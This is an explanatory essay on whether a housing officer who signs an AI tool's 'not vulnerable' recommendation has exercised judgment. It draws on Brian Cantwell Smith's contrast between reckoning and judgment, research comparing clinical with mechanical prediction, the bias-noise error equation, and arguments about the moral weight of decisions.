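# Whether AI Recommendations Can Count as Human Judgment

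## What it means to judge, and what an AI recommendation is

Public authorities, courts and hospitals use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to advise people who make decisions about others. A system's output may be a score, a ranking or a text, and it is a recommendation when it proposes a conclusion or an action to a person who is formally free to reject it. Philosophers, lawyers and decision researchers disagree about whether anyone exercises judgment when that person accepts the proposal, and if so, who. Judgment in this dispute means at least reaching a conclusion about a case in a way that is responsive to reasons, but the parties disagree about what else it requires.

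Legal rights can depend on whether an official who follows a machine's recommendation was meaningfully involved in the decision or only signed it. Huq (2026) explains in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that, since February 2026, people in the UK who face a significant decision based solely on automated processing have had specific safeguards, including rights to human intervention and to contest the decision. Those safeguards do not extend to decisions with "meaningful human involvement", which means human participation substantial enough that the law does not treat the decision as automated.

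### The housing officer

In a case adapted from Huq, a single man with no children applies to an English council as homeless. He reports depression, and his file holds the application form, a letter from his doctor and interview notes. The council has not found him a home by other means, so a housing officer must decide whether he is "vulnerable" under the homelessness legislation. A software tool processes the application and returns "not vulnerable", and the officer signs the refusal letter.

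The council's long-term duty to house this man depends on the finding. According to *Priority need of vulnerable people and people living with them*, a guide by the housing charity Shelter, a council must provide interim accommodation if it has reason to believe that a homeless applicant might be eligible and have a priority need. It has a long-term housing duty only if it is satisfied that the need exists. Some applicants, such as pregnant women, have a priority need automatically, but this man has one only if he is vulnerable.

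The UK government's *Homelessness Code of Guidance* calls vulnerability "a matter of evaluative judgement". The officer has to compare the applicant with an ordinary person who became homeless, considering all the relevant circumstances together. The guidance tells councils to take into account advice from doctors and social services, but says the council makes the final decision on vulnerability. Officers were taking advice on this question long before anyone offered them software, so some of the puzzles about AI recommendations already arose with human advice.

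The example leaves out what the officer did between seeing the recommendation and signing. The officer may have spent an hour on the file or ten seconds. This omission is deliberate, because most of the dispute is about what the officer must do in that time for the decision to count as human judgment.

### Three questions about one signature

People who argue over such cases often run three questions together:

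- Is the tool's output itself a judgment?
- Has the officer judged by adopting it?
- Is the resulting judgment a good one?

How people use the word "judgment" doesn't settle whether an AI's output is one. Computer scientists use the term "LLM-as-a-judge" for a large language model (LLM), a system that generates text, when they use it to score or compare things. *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) instead describes a human judgment as a commitment with consequences for the person who makes it, and a language model's "judgment" as a prediction about which words come next. Sales (2025), a judge of the UK Supreme Court, defined AI in a lecture as computers performing tasks that "previously required human intelligence and the application of on-the-spot judgment". His definition leaves open whether a machine that performs such a task is judging.

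What the output is does not determine whether the officer has judged. An officer who copies the conclusion of the doctor's letter into the refusal may have judged nothing, even though the letter plainly contains a judgment. A nurse who reads a thermometer, looks at the patient and concludes that the fever is dangerous has made a judgment, although the thermometer reading is not one.

The quality of a decision is also independent of whether the officer judged. An officer can study the file carefully and reach the wrong decision, or sign the letter unread and be right. So a council that proves its tool is 95% accurate has not proved that its officers judge. Likewise, an applicant who proves that the officer never opened his file has not shown that he is vulnerable, although he may well have shown that the council should reconsider his case.

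### From prediction to decision

Suppose the tool works in two stages and first estimates a probability of 0.2 that the applicant would come to serious harm if he stayed homeless. This is a prediction, an estimate of something nobody yet knows, and it includes no proposal about what to do.

Somebody has to choose a cut-off to turn a score of 0.2 into "not vulnerable". *Prediction, Judgment and Complexity* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018) gives economists a way to describe that choice. It treats AI as an improvement in prediction technology and reserves the word "judgment" for determining payoffs, which means working out how good or bad the results of an action would be in each possible state of the world. A simple calculation applies this idea to the housing case. Let *p* be the probability of serious harm, *R* the loss from wrongly refusing a man who needed help, and *A* the loss from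 wrongly accepting one who did not. Refusal has an expected loss of *pR* and acceptance an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*A*, so acceptance has the lower expected loss whenever *p* is greater than *A*/(*A* + *R*). The cut-off is 0.5 if the two mistakes are equally bad, which makes a man with a score of 0.2 "not vulnerable", but it drops to 0.1 if wrongful refusal is nine times as bad, which makes the same man "vulnerable".

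The label on the screen is the recommendation, and it already reflects somebody's view of how bad each mistake would be. In the economists' sense, the person who exercised judgment was whoever set the cut-off, perhaps years earlier and without this applicant in mind. A companion paper, *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence* (Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb, 2018), says that people exercise judgment when nobody can describe the objective in code. By that definition, the officer still has something to judge only where the tool's designers failed to write down everything that matters, as they probably did with a question as open as vulnerability.

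The officer may then exercise judgment in the broader sense, by relating the recommendation to the doctor's letter and the interview and concluding that the man is or is not vulnerable for reasons that bear on him. *Man and machine* (2026), which analyses AI advice to criminal courts, describes what a person might add at this stage. The system predicts from recorded characteristics such as age, charges and criminal history. A human judge can use the same record and also consider things the data leave out, such as expressions of remorse. But the judge is also susceptible to noise, from fatigue to a defendant's demeanour. The human step can therefore make the result worse, and the fact that it took place does not show that it was done well.

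The decision is the step that commits the council, which in the example is signing the letter. Decisions and judgments can each occur without the other. An officer who signs without reading has made a decision, whether or not the officer has also made a judgment. A colleague who reads the file and concludes that the man is obviously vulnerable has made a judgment but not a decision, because that conclusion doesn't commit the council.

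Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, makes similar distinctions for organisations. He separates prediction, machine evaluation (checking a case against a stated criterion), organisational judgement (settling which grounds matter and what to conclude from them) and authorisation (settling whether those grounds are enough to act on). He separates them because one can become cheap while the others stay expensive. For a fraction of a penny, a system can competently establish that a case satisfies a rubric without settling whether the rubric captures what the organisation ought to care about. Hill distinguishes these by function and does not claim that "judgment" has only one proper use, which seems right because the word has many uses.

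### How a tool arrives at "not vulnerable"

The tool in the example could be one of several kinds. The simplest is a points scheme. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) describes one that over a thousand North American communities have adopted for homelessness services. An assessor asks the applicant a set of questions (35 for a single adult) and adds up the answers under a fixed rubric, so anyone could check the total by hand.

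Developers build a predictive score from records of earlier applicants whose outcomes they know. An algorithm finds patterns linking the applicants' recorded characteristics to those outcomes, then applies the patterns to a new applicant. In St. Louis, researchers used this method to score households as low, medium or high risk of returning to homelessness within two years. The reliability of a score depends on the quality of the records and the testing. A score also predicts only the outcome in the records, so the St. Louis scores estimate a household's risk of returning to homelessness, which is different from how vulnerable the household is.

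A language model needs no record of outcomes. Its developers train it on a very large body of text to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, and usually train it further to follow instructions. It produces its answer token by token, and because the software normally draws each token from a set of probabilities, the same prompt can yield a different answer the next time. Pokharel and colleagues gave several models a written description of two services, a night shelter and scarcer long-term housing, then the details of two households, and told the models to assign one household to each service. The models' choices between pairs of households resembled those of lay people, but their full rankings changed from run to run and did not match one another or the official scores.

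*Can LLMs Rank?* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2026) extends the same team's work by separating two kinds of inconsistency. Within a single run, a model may put household A before B, B before C, and C before A, so that no ranking fits its answers. Across runs, it may produce rankings that are each coherent but contradict one another. Of the three model families the team tested, Llama was the most coherent within a run and Qwen the most stable between runs. Newer models may do better on both. The result still matters for the housing officer, who sees only one answer and cannot tell whether a second query would have returned the opposite.

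Software can supply the reasons too. A council that refuses an applicant must give him enough information to understand why and to assess his chances of challenging the decision, according to Shelter's *Priority need refusal letters*. Predictive AI can match a new case to past ones and recommend the result they received, and generative AI may then reliably write out reasons for that result, as AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) points out. An officer could sign a letter whose conclusion and reasons both came from a machine, so a well-argued letter is weaker evidence than it used to be that somebody has thought about the case.

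### Three senses of "judgment"

Part of the trouble is that the word names at least three things in ordinary and learned use.

Judgment can mean the mental act of affirming or denying a claim. A person may read "this man is not vulnerable" and merely consider it, without affirming or denying it. So the fact that the officer read the screen does not show whether the officer made a judgment.

Judgment can also mean an ability. Kant connected the two senses. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Theory of Judgment*, he held that a judgment is the characteristic output of a "power of judgment", a capacity he took to be innate. In everyday speech the ability comes in degrees, and "she has good judgment" is praise. *Judging How to Think with AI as a Tool for Thought* (Parsons, 2026) defines judgment as the capacity to manage commitments, that is, to determine what to accept,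 reject, verify, defer, revise or endorse. Someone can have this ability and not use it, as an officer with twenty years' experience may do when signing forty letters in an afternoon.

In law, a judgment is a court's ruling on the rights and liabilities of the parties. It is the court's ruling and binds the parties regardless of who drafted it or what the judge was thinking. A council's decision letter resembles a court judgment in that its force comes from an office and a procedure. People who use "judgment" in this sense will find it odd to ask whether the officer "really" judged, though for people who mean the mental act, that is the only natural question.

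### Judging at all and judging well

A bad judgment is still a judgment. An officer who reads everything but gives too little weight to the doctor's letter has judged poorly. If the officer had approved the refusal by pressing a key by accident, that would not be a judgment at all. The conditions for making a judgment are therefore different from the conditions for judging well. A valid judgment, as distinct from a valid argument in logic, meets both sets of conditions, so it is the person's own and deserves to be relied on.

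It is hard in practice to distinguish judging badly from not judging at all. Under the government's guidance, councils should not use a fixed age beyond which an applicant automatically counts as vulnerable. Suppose an officer does so anyway and refuses everyone under 70 who relies on old age. The officer could equally be described as judging each case by a crude rule or as sorting cases without judging them. The time spent on each file raises the same problem. An hour is better than ten minutes, but it is doubtful that an officer who spends two seconds on a file is judging it at all.

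Demands of both kinds recur across the literature, and most fall under four headings. *Awareness* means that the officer knows there is a judgment to make, knows the applicant's case, and knows the tool's role and limits. *Method* is how the officer gets from the evidence, including the tool's output, to a conclusion. The *environment* is the time, information, authority, incentives and feedback the officer works under. *Criteria* are the standards the officer uses to assess the applicant, wherever they came from. This grouping is a convenience, not an established theory, and other writers divide the subject differently. Hill lists five constraints that may tighten as machine evaluation gets cheaper: grounding in evidence, criteria, independence between evaluators, attention, and authority to intervene. Parsons lists eight recurring acts, from initiating the use of AI to owning the result.

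Four views of judgment disagree about which of these demands a person must meet in order to judge at all.

- On one view only a committed judge can judge, one to whom it matters whether the conclusion is true; the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith calls what present computers do "reckoning" instead.
- Another view holds that accuracy is what matters, so that the test of any judgment, human or machine, is how often its source gets such cases right.
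- A third holds that a recommendation becomes the officer's judgment when the officer makes it their own, wherever it began.
- The last holds that law and institutions settle who has judged, by assigning the power to decide and the duty to answer for the decision.

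## The view that only a committed judge can judge

Brian Cantwell Smith, a philosopher who died in 2025, took the word "reckoning" from Thomas Hobbes, who held in the seventeenth century that reason is nothing but reckoning. Smith thought computers had shown how far reckoning can go and what it leaves out. In his 2019 book *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that no existing AI system judges anything, however good its answers are.

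Smith used "reckoning" to mean manipulating representations without understanding what they are about. A representation is anything that stands for something else, such as the entry "depression: yes" in an applicant's record. *On Brian Cantwell Smith and the Promise of AI* (Mitchell, 2026) quotes the book's definition of judgment as "dispassionate deliberative thought, grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action". Mitchell, an AI researcher and a friend of Smith's, explains that "dispassionate" here means fair and open-minded. It does not mean indifferent, because Smith thought a person who judges has to care how things really are.

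### Treating the world as real

Smith first requires a judge to think about the world itself and not only about a description of it. *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (Keer, 2022) reproduces his example. A user tells a computer to copy a file to the memory stick in its drive, but a trickster swaps the stick just before copying starts, and the computer copies the file to the wrong one. A person could make the same mistake, but Smith's point is that the computer cannot distinguish the particular stick the user had in mind from whatever fits the description "the stick in the drive". A programmer could make it check serial numbers, but a serial number is one more description, and a counterfeit could match it.

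Something similar could happen in the housing case if a clerk put another man's medical letter into the applicant's file. The tool would return a result for a patient who does not exist. The officer might also miss the mix-up, but on hearing of it would understand that the finding was supposed to be about the man who applied and now had little to support it.

A judge must also let the world overrule the representation when the two conflict, which Smith calls deferring. In an essay for Scientific American, *What's Still Lacking in Artificial Intelligence*, he imagines seeing his coffee cup leap two inches into the air. Cups don't do that, so he would look for the mistake in his own perception, suspecting that he had blinked or that somebody had jostled the desk.

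Smith requires a judge to care about the difference between appearance and reality as well as be able to tell them apart. In a phrase he borrows from the philosopher John Haugeland, the judge must "give a damn". He also requires stakes, meaning real threats to which the judge is vulnerable. The essay doesn't explain how direct these threats have to be. The housing officer is presumably not at risk of homelessness, so the officer's stakes would have to be professional or moral, such as a reprimand or the knowledge of having turned away a sick man who needed help.

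Finally, a judge is answerable for errors in the categories used as well as in the conclusion. Smith calls dividing the world into objects and properties "registering" it. Taylor's review of Smith's book for the London Review of Books, *insanely complicated hopelessly inadequate*, describes how Smith illustrates this with a map of the islands in an Ontario bay and an aerial photograph that also shows the land under the water. The map has a definite number of islands, but in the photograph it is hard to tell where an island ends or how many there are. Taylor concludes that people get by with imperfect categories because they know the categories are imperfect. Smith's example of someone who doesn't know this is a child who protests, "But I did everything you said!" after allowing a catastrophe.

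Under these requirements, somebody who judges that the applicant is not vulnerable has to hold that he really isn't, mind if he is, and accept that facts about him could show the finding, or the categories behind it, to be wrong. According to Smith, present AI systems do none of this, so their outputs are not judgments. Raising a tool's accuracy from 80% to 99.9% would not change that. Smith did not reserve judgment for humans, and he expected people to live one day alongside "synthetic intelligent creatures". In the passage Mitchell quotes, he was frightened that people would use reckoning systems where a situation needs judgment, and would then start to expect only reckoning from one another.

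### Cases that no rule settles

Smith compared judgment to phronesis, Aristotle's term for practical wisdom, which is the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. In *Seven Elements of Phronesis*, Koutsikouri, Hylving and colleagues (2023) divide this ability into openness to what one does not know, emotions, sensory perception, experience, intuition, general knowledge and technical skill. In their example, a good emergency nurse collects the standard information and stays alert to the chance that a routine case hides something serious. They argue that an automated system cannot stay alert in this way, because it works from known data towards goals already set for it. They conclude that most of the seven elements do not transfer to machines. Their paper is conceptual, and they did not test any system for the abilities they say machines lack.

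The political theorist Hannah Arendt drew a similar contrast in 1971, writing about the Pentagon Papers, a leaked US government history of the Vietnam War. She complained that officials who attached percentages to risks and returns had calculated when they should have judged. According to Iannuccilli's *A Philosophical Approach to Judicial AI* (2025), her general view is that people always face particular situations and have no ready criteria that settle them. The housing officer does have some criteria, in a legal test and pages of guidance, but no rule settles whether this man's depression is severe enough.

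Iannuccilli worries that people who use AI advice will come to see themselves as merely carrying out the system's decisions. He proposes a tool that presents arguments for several conflicting answers, so that the user still has something to decide. In a mock-up about allocating intensive-care beds, users must write down their first thoughts, wait, and give moral reasons before they can confirm a choice. The mock-up shows what such a tool could look like, but not whether people who use it judge better.

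Arendt's argument is most convincing against a points scheme, whose designers fixed the weights before the applicant applied. It is less convincing against a language model, which has no fixed rubric and can respond to a doctor's letter unlike any in its training data. The committed-judge view can exclude the model's answer only with an argument about what kind of thing that answer is.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* divides human judgment into seven stages and contrasts each with a different process in the language model. For instance, people start from perception and social contact, while the model starts from text, which can omit the tone of voice that makes "say that again and see what happens" a threat. The stages closest to Smith's concerns are motivation, metacognition (monitoring one's own uncertainty) and value. According to the paper, the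 model has no aims of its own, cannot suspend judgment, and loses nothing when it is wrong.

The paper calls the resulting danger "Epistemia", a condition in which a plausible text takes the place of an evaluation. Readers feel they have an answer without having done the work of reaching it: "Judgment is not exercised; it is consumed." This can happen even when the answer is correct. An officer who reads three fluent paragraphs on why the applicant is not vulnerable may feel that somebody has weighed the applicant's case, although nobody has.

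Some of the contrasts seem too sharp. For example, language models can decline to answer or express doubt. The paper treats such statements as more generated text, with no real uncertainty behind them. Whether that is fair depends on what a machine's behaviour can ever show about the machine, which is also a problem for Smith's view.

### Judgments already inside the calculation

Arendt's contrast suggests that calculation can replace judgment. Stader, a philosopher who draws on her work, argues that it cannot, because a calculation has no meaning or purpose until people give it one. The argument applies even to a machine that bakes cakes. A recipe may call for a dash of salt, and a cook learns with practice how much that is. The machine's programmer has to decide exactly how much salt to add, when and where. Each decision is a small judgment that the machine cannot reconsider. Neural networks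 adjust their own internal settings during training, but they still need people to select the data, define the task and interpret the results.

Stader concludes that people can only use an algorithm's output in a "prejudiced" way, in the older sense of relying on judgments made beforehand. Everyone does this constantly because nobody has time to judge everything afresh, and Stader doesn't condemn it. But Stader demands that designers disclose the assumptions they built in, so that users can at least reflect on them.

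If an officer signs the refusal without reading it, Smith would say that nobody has judged. On Stader's account, several people have, including whoever chose the data and whoever set the cut-off, and the officer is relying on them without knowing it. That seems a better description of where the tool's apparent good sense comes from. But it doesn't help the applicant much, since none of those people judged whether he is vulnerable.

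### What a correct answer leaves out

Susienka argues in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) that a person could have a complaint about receiving an AI tool's decision even if the tool were never wrong. Her argument concerns high-stakes decisions inside relationships that already carry duties, such as a judge's towards a defendant or a doctor's towards a patient. People in these positions owe the other person what Stephen Darwall calls recognition respect, which is due to anyone for being a human moral agent. To show it, somebody has to take in what the decision will do to this person's life and endorse the decision with that in mind. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight.

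In Susienka's view, someone who only reports a system's conclusion has not taken responsibility for applying it to a particular person, and the system cannot take that responsibility either. So the person is denied something even when the conclusion is right. She thinks the people who hand over the decision also get less practice at taking responsibility for their own society. She does not discuss housing officers, but an official who decides whether a council will house a sick man seems to have the sort of relationship with him that she describes.

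Susienka doubts that it is enough to compromise by letting the machine recommend and having a person sign, with power to override. Few people will override a system when their workplace rewards them for going along with it. She also quotes a 2019 report by the legal scholar Karen Yeung, who warns that supervisors can become "moral crumple zones", people whose main function is to take the blame for a system they only partly control. Yeung borrowed the phrase from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. An officer in that position is accountable for the refusal, but may never have taken responsibility for it in Susienka's sense.

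Susienka's argument concerns what people owe one another, not what judgment is. Someone could believe that a future machine will judge in the full sense and still think the applicant deserves a human decision. Susienka herself says that even if a machine could bear the moral weight, whether people should hand that weight over would remain an open question.

The argument also leaves open how much this loss matters compared with others. A homeless man might well prefer a correct acceptance from a machine to a mistaken refusal from an officer who felt the gravity of the decision. Susienka claims only that people have a right to a human decision in "at least some" high-stakes cases, and she wants public debate to settle which. One of her supporting claims, that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probability, is too strong, because the doctor's letter also relies on what usually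 happens to patients with such symptoms. But she is right that somebody should ask whether the generalisation fits this man.

### A standard that people often miss

Smith may ask too much of people. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023), a review essay on his book and a book by the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, calls his conception of judgment "highly idealized" and finds its implications for the use of AI less clear than he suggests. Humans regularly fall short of that ideal, and many jobs require something closer to reckoning. If officers seldom meet the standard, their ability to meet it is a weak reason to keep them in the process.

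Smith also gives no test for which tasks need judgment. The essay draws a possible one from Coeckelbergh, who treats judgment as something citizens develop by considering one another's points of view. On this test, political decisions would need judgment and purely technical ones would not. The vulnerability finding would count as political, since it concerns what a community owes to one of its members. But most decisions about people would also count as political, so the test would rule out few of them.

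*Beyond Epistemia* (Cabitza and Colombo, 2026) makes a related criticism of the fault-lines paper, which it says compares a human being who has a body, colleagues and institutions with a language model in isolation. People misread situations, express unwarranted confidence and rationalise. When human conclusions are reliable, it is often because written records, adversarial review and procedural checks have caught the errors. Cabitza and Colombo point out that astronomers can build knowledge on what a telescope shows, even though it doesn't perceive anything. They agree that a language model lacks understanding and responsibility, so their criticism doesn't show that its output is a judgment. But it does weaken any inference that a lone officer with a pile of files is superior because the model has these deficiencies.

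Smith can answer the charge of idealism, because he writes that humans have judgment "at their best" and describes it as a standard to which human thinking must aspire. People can fall short of a standard without refuting it. An officer who signs a recommendation without reading it has failed to judge, but the tool has not failed, because it was never trying to judge.

This seems right, but an ideal that people usually fall short of cannot separate the decisions somebody judged from the ones nobody did, which is what the applicant wants to know. The view therefore needs a lower threshold, perhaps that the officer holds that the man really isn't vulnerable, would mind being wrong, and would reconsider if the facts turned out otherwise. A tired officer with a dull file can meet this threshold and still judge badly. Evidence that simple formulas often predict better than experts doesn't count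 against it, since that evidence concerns how well committed judges perform.

### Commitment and performance

A lower threshold is also easier for a machine to meet. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) argue that people should start from behaviour when judging whether a machine has a mind, as they do with each other, because nobody observes another mind directly. They cite the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad's argument that if a lifelong pen-pal turned out to be a machine, it would be arbitrary to deny for that reason alone that it had a mind. Behaviour gives grounds for ascribing a mind, although further evidence can overturn that conclusion.

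Grzankowski and colleagues examine two common arguments against attributing mental states to language models. The first is that a model's ability breaks down when the task changes slightly. They answer that the failure may have another cause. Language models have miscounted the letters in "strawberry", for example, because they receive words in chunks and not letter by letter. People also make systematic errors, and nobody concludes from this that people cannot reason. The second argument explains a model's behaviour by its causal history, as the fault-lines paper does when it traces a model's answers to next-token prediction. Grzankowski and colleagues find neither argument decisive and say that both tend to presuppose their conclusions.

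They conclude that it can be reasonable to ascribe beliefs and desires to language models, because those notions can be understood in undemanding terms, but they urge more caution about conscious experience. A lot then depends on whether "caring whether one is right" belongs with beliefs and desires or with conscious experience. If it means a stable tendency to check, correct and stand by one's conclusions, a machine could have it and researchers could test for it. The language models that Pokharel and colleagues asked to rank households would have done poorly on such a test, since their rankings changed from run to run, though human assessors are not perfectly consistent either. If caring means that something is at stake for the one who cares, it is much less clear how to test for it.

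Smith seems to intend the second meaning, but his book is unclear on this point. Keer, a sympathetic reader, could not always tell whether Smith was sketching a specific mechanism or leaving room for a theory nobody has yet worked out.

If commitment left no trace in behaviour, the problem would arise for humans too, because a council could not tell a committed officer from one who only appeared committed. Defenders of the view can reply that commitment, like pain, may exist without being easy to detect. They can add that with people we have more to go on than behaviour. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that each of us can reason from our own case to others who are built and live as we do. This is a good reason to believe that the officer is capable of commitment, but it is not evidence that the officer was committed to this particular refusal.

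Several of Smith's 2019 claims about what AI can do are now out of date. He described deep learning as "shallow inference" over many weakly related variables, and attributed deep, many-step inference to older, logic-based programs. Deep learning systems now reason in long chains too. Mitchell mentions gold medals in mathematics competitions and complex computer code, and AI has since gone well beyond that. In the coffee cup example, people and machines can no longer be told apart by their answers, since a current language model that reads about a leaping cup can suggest a jolted desk or a trick of the eye. Smith also asked whether more data, faster processors and better algorithms would bring deep learning systems level with humans, and answered "No, it will not." If that is a prediction about performance on tasks, it looks much less safe than it did in 2019.

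Smith also wrote that no approach to AI had "even begun to wrestle with" how to construct judgment. Mitchell believes this is still true, but there has been at least one attempt. *The Biomimetic Architecture of Software 4.0* (2026) describes software that checks each action a neural network proposes against a model of the system's own limits and dependencies, and presents this as satisfying Smith's distinction. Yet the paper describes the stakes as "human-borne". The design may provide a way to catch errors, but people still have to do the caring, so it does not meet Smith's standard for judgment.

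His central claim was that nothing matters to these systems. Mitchell agrees, though she presents this as her opinion. The claim is not about performance, so better performance has not refuted it, and its defenders can't count an AI system's mistakes as evidence for it.

### What the officer has to add

On this view, an officer who relies on the doctor's letter is relying on somebody's judgment, because the doctor examined the man, believes what the letter says and can be asked to defend it. With the tool, nobody believes that the man is not vulnerable until the officer does, so the officer has to commit to that judgment personally and not just adopt the output.

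The officer can still agree with the tool, but it matters whether the officer means "he is not vulnerable" or only "the system returned 'not vulnerable'". The signature looks the same either way, though the difference might show the next morning if the doctor rang to say that the man had recently been in hospital. An officer who had judged would see that the finding was now in doubt and want to review it. One who had only passed on the output might answer that the form had been complete and the system had processed it correctly, which is the child's defence in Smith's example.

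It is harder to settle how much the officer must take responsibility for. Smith advised using reckoning systems only where people are prepared to answer for every category, inference and piece of data involved. No housing officer could do that for a predictive score built from thousands of old records, so his advice, read strictly, would rule out most of the tools councils might buy. Under a looser version, the officer would have to answer for the conclusion about this man, including any part that came from a system the officer cannot inspect.

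## The view that accuracy is what matters

People who hold the accuracy view start from the fact that a mistaken refusal leaves a sick man without housing whether or not the officer who signed it cared about him. They treat a judgment as an assessment, such as "this man is not vulnerable", whose value depends on how often its source is right about such cases and how far off it is when wrong. Commitment matters only if it makes the source more accurate. They apply the same test to doctors, housing officers and software, and their main support is seventy years of research comparing experts with simple formulas.

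### Experts against formulas

The American psychologist Paul Meehl began this research with his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, on two ways of combining information about a person. Grove and Meehl later defined them in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. The clinical method relies on informal thought, sometimes with discussion among colleagues, as when an officer reads a file and forms an impression. The mechanical method applies a fixed procedure, such as an equation or a points scheme.

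Meehl reviewed about twenty studies that compared clinical with statistical prediction, and the clinicians did better in almost none of them. In *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, Grove credits him with showing, against many objections, that practitioners do have to choose between the two. One objection was that a sensible practitioner would use both. Meehl answered that when the two disagree, the practitioner still has to follow one of them.

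*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, by Grove, Zald and colleagues, pooled the studies of human health and behaviour that had accumulated by 2000. Formulas were about 10% more accurate than experts on average. In one count of the 136 studies, formulas did clearly better in 63, experts did clearly better in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 65. The experts' training and experience made no measurable difference. The formulas' lead was larger when the experts had interview material, which weakens the case that the interview is the housing officer's main advantage.

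Later reviews also found statistical methods more accurate than experts, though the size of the gap varies. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006) covered 67 studies of mental health practitioners and found statistical methods "somewhat" more accurate. In *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions*, Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues looked at employers and universities choosing between applicants, and made sure that the formula never had information the experts lacked. Using a formula still improved the prediction of job performance by more than 50%, measured by the correlation between the prediction and the later result.

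Experts and formulas did about equally well in nearly half of the studies that Grove and colleagues counted. The evidence shows that experts are seldom better than formulas, which are also cheaper to use, but it doesn't show that formulas are usually much better.

Kuncel and colleagues attribute the gap to how people combine information. A researcher can use an expert's past ratings to calculate how much weight the expert gave, on average, to each piece of information. A formula using those average weights usually predicts better than the expert, because experts depart from their own usual weights, for instance by counting past achievements more heavily for one candidate than for another. These departures mostly don't reflect insight, since the expert would otherwise beat the formula. Experts typically add close to nothing beyond what a formula provides. *Man and machine* reports a similar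 result from US bail hearings, where a model trained to copy the judges' decisions would have reduced crime more than the judges did.

People may also use less of the evidence than they believe. Judges setting bail say they consider many factors, but *Man and machine* describes an experiment in which a rule with only two factors best fit the decisions of 75.5% of participants. Hannah Arendt complained of officials who calculated when they should have judged, and some people who believe they are judging seem to be calculating too, with fewer inputs than a formula would use.

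### Good reasoning as reliable reasoning

In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment* (2005), the philosophers Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout drew on this research for a general account of good reasoning. They wanted a theory that would help people reason better, whereas philosophers often test such theories against their intuitions about imagined cases. They thought the research on formulas already showed one way to improve reasoning. On their account, people reason well when they use methods that are reliable across a wide range of situations, take little effort for the accuracy they bring, and address problems worth solving.

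Suppose the housing officer spends an hour on each file and is still no more accurate than the tool. By Bishop and Trout's standard, the hour is no sign of good judgment, and the officer might have done more good by using the time to telephone doctors. An expert may find it hard to follow a rule that ignores details that seem important, but that feeling isn't evidence against the rule.

But a method is reliable only for a particular task and a particular group of people. A score that predicts returns to homelessness in St. Louis has no track record of judging who is vulnerable under English law. *Man and machine* finds that even for US criminal courts, where researchers have studied such tools for years, the evidence cannot establish with confidence which tool predicts best or how well a tool would predict outside the setting where it was studied. So a council that adopts the accuracy view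 has a duty to test its tool on its own applicants.

### Judgment as measurement

*Noise* (2021), by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, describes judgment as measurement in which the instrument is a human mind. A bathroom scale can show bias, by reading two kilos heavy every morning, or noise, by giving scattered readings when the same person steps on it several times.

Noise among housing officers could have several sources. One officer may be stricter than the others in general. Another may be no stricter overall but harder on applicants with depression than on those with back pain. The same officer may decide differently before and after lunch. Organisations rarely notice these differences, because they seldom have two people decide the same case. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company that did. Its executives expected two underwriters pricing the same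 case to differ by about 10%, but the typical difference was 55%.

The book's error equation combines the two kinds of fault. An error is the estimate minus the true value. Bias is the average error, *b*, and any single error is *b* plus some deviation *d*. Its square is *b*² + 2*bd* + *d*². Over many cases the deviations average out to zero, so the middle term disappears. The average of *d*² is the square of the noise, when noise means the standard deviation of the errors. This leaves:

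mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Suppose an officer and a formula both estimate applicants' risk of serious harm, in percentage points. The officer is less biased than the formula but much less consistent.

| Source of the estimate | Bias | Noise | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One officer | 4 | 10 | 16 + 100 = 116 |
| Formula | 6 | 0 | 36 + 0 = 36 |
| Average of five officers | 4 | 4.5 | 16 + 20 = 36 |

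The officer's mean squared error is more than three times the formula's, although the officer's bias is smaller. Averaging the estimates of five independent officers divides the square of the noise by five, which makes their error equal to the formula's, and adding a sixth officer would make it lower. So machines have no inherent advantage under the equation. Few councils could afford five officers for each file, but some machines are noisy too, such as the language models whose rankings of households changed.

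The error equation counts an estimate that is ten points too high and one that is ten points too low as equally bad. That is reasonable for an estimate of risk, since the cut-off chosen afterwards can account for one mistake being worse than the other. But choosing the cut-off is what Agrawal and colleagues call judgment, and the equation cannot determine where the cut-off should be.

### What a person knows and the tool does not

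*Man and machine* uses symbols to express its contrast between a tool and a human judge. The machine's prediction is *f*(*X*), where *X* is the recorded facts. The human's is *g*(*X*, *U*, *ε*), where *U* is the relevant facts missing from the data and *ε* is noise. The functions *f* and *g* are how each turns information into a prediction.

An officer who has more information than the tool can still predict less accurately. Suppose, for simplicity, that both weigh the recorded facts equally well, and that the officer also reads the unrecorded facts correctly but adds some noise. The officer is then more accurate on average if, and only if, the unrecorded facts matter more than the noise. If those facts typically shift an applicant's risk by 5 points and the officer's noise is 10 points, the tool's mean squared error is 25 and the officer's is 100, leaving aside whatever neither could have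 foreseen.

Average accuracy hides the cases where a single fact should override the prediction. In Meehl's example, an equation gives a 90% chance that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, but he has just broken his leg. Anybody who knew this would disregard the equation. Such facts are decisive, but each is so rare that no designer would think to include it. For the housing applicant, the fact might be that the sister who made sure he took his medication moved abroad last week.

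Suppose that the tool is exactly right in 99 cases out of 100 and off by 50 points in the last, because of a fact of this kind. Its mean squared error is again 25. An officer who used the tool's figure in the 99 cases and made a personal estimate in the last, with the usual noise of 10, would reduce the error to 1. But people who look for broken legs find them where there are none. If the officer replaced the tool's figure with a personal estimate in 25 cases, only one of which involved a real broken leg, the error would be 25, the same as using the tool alone.

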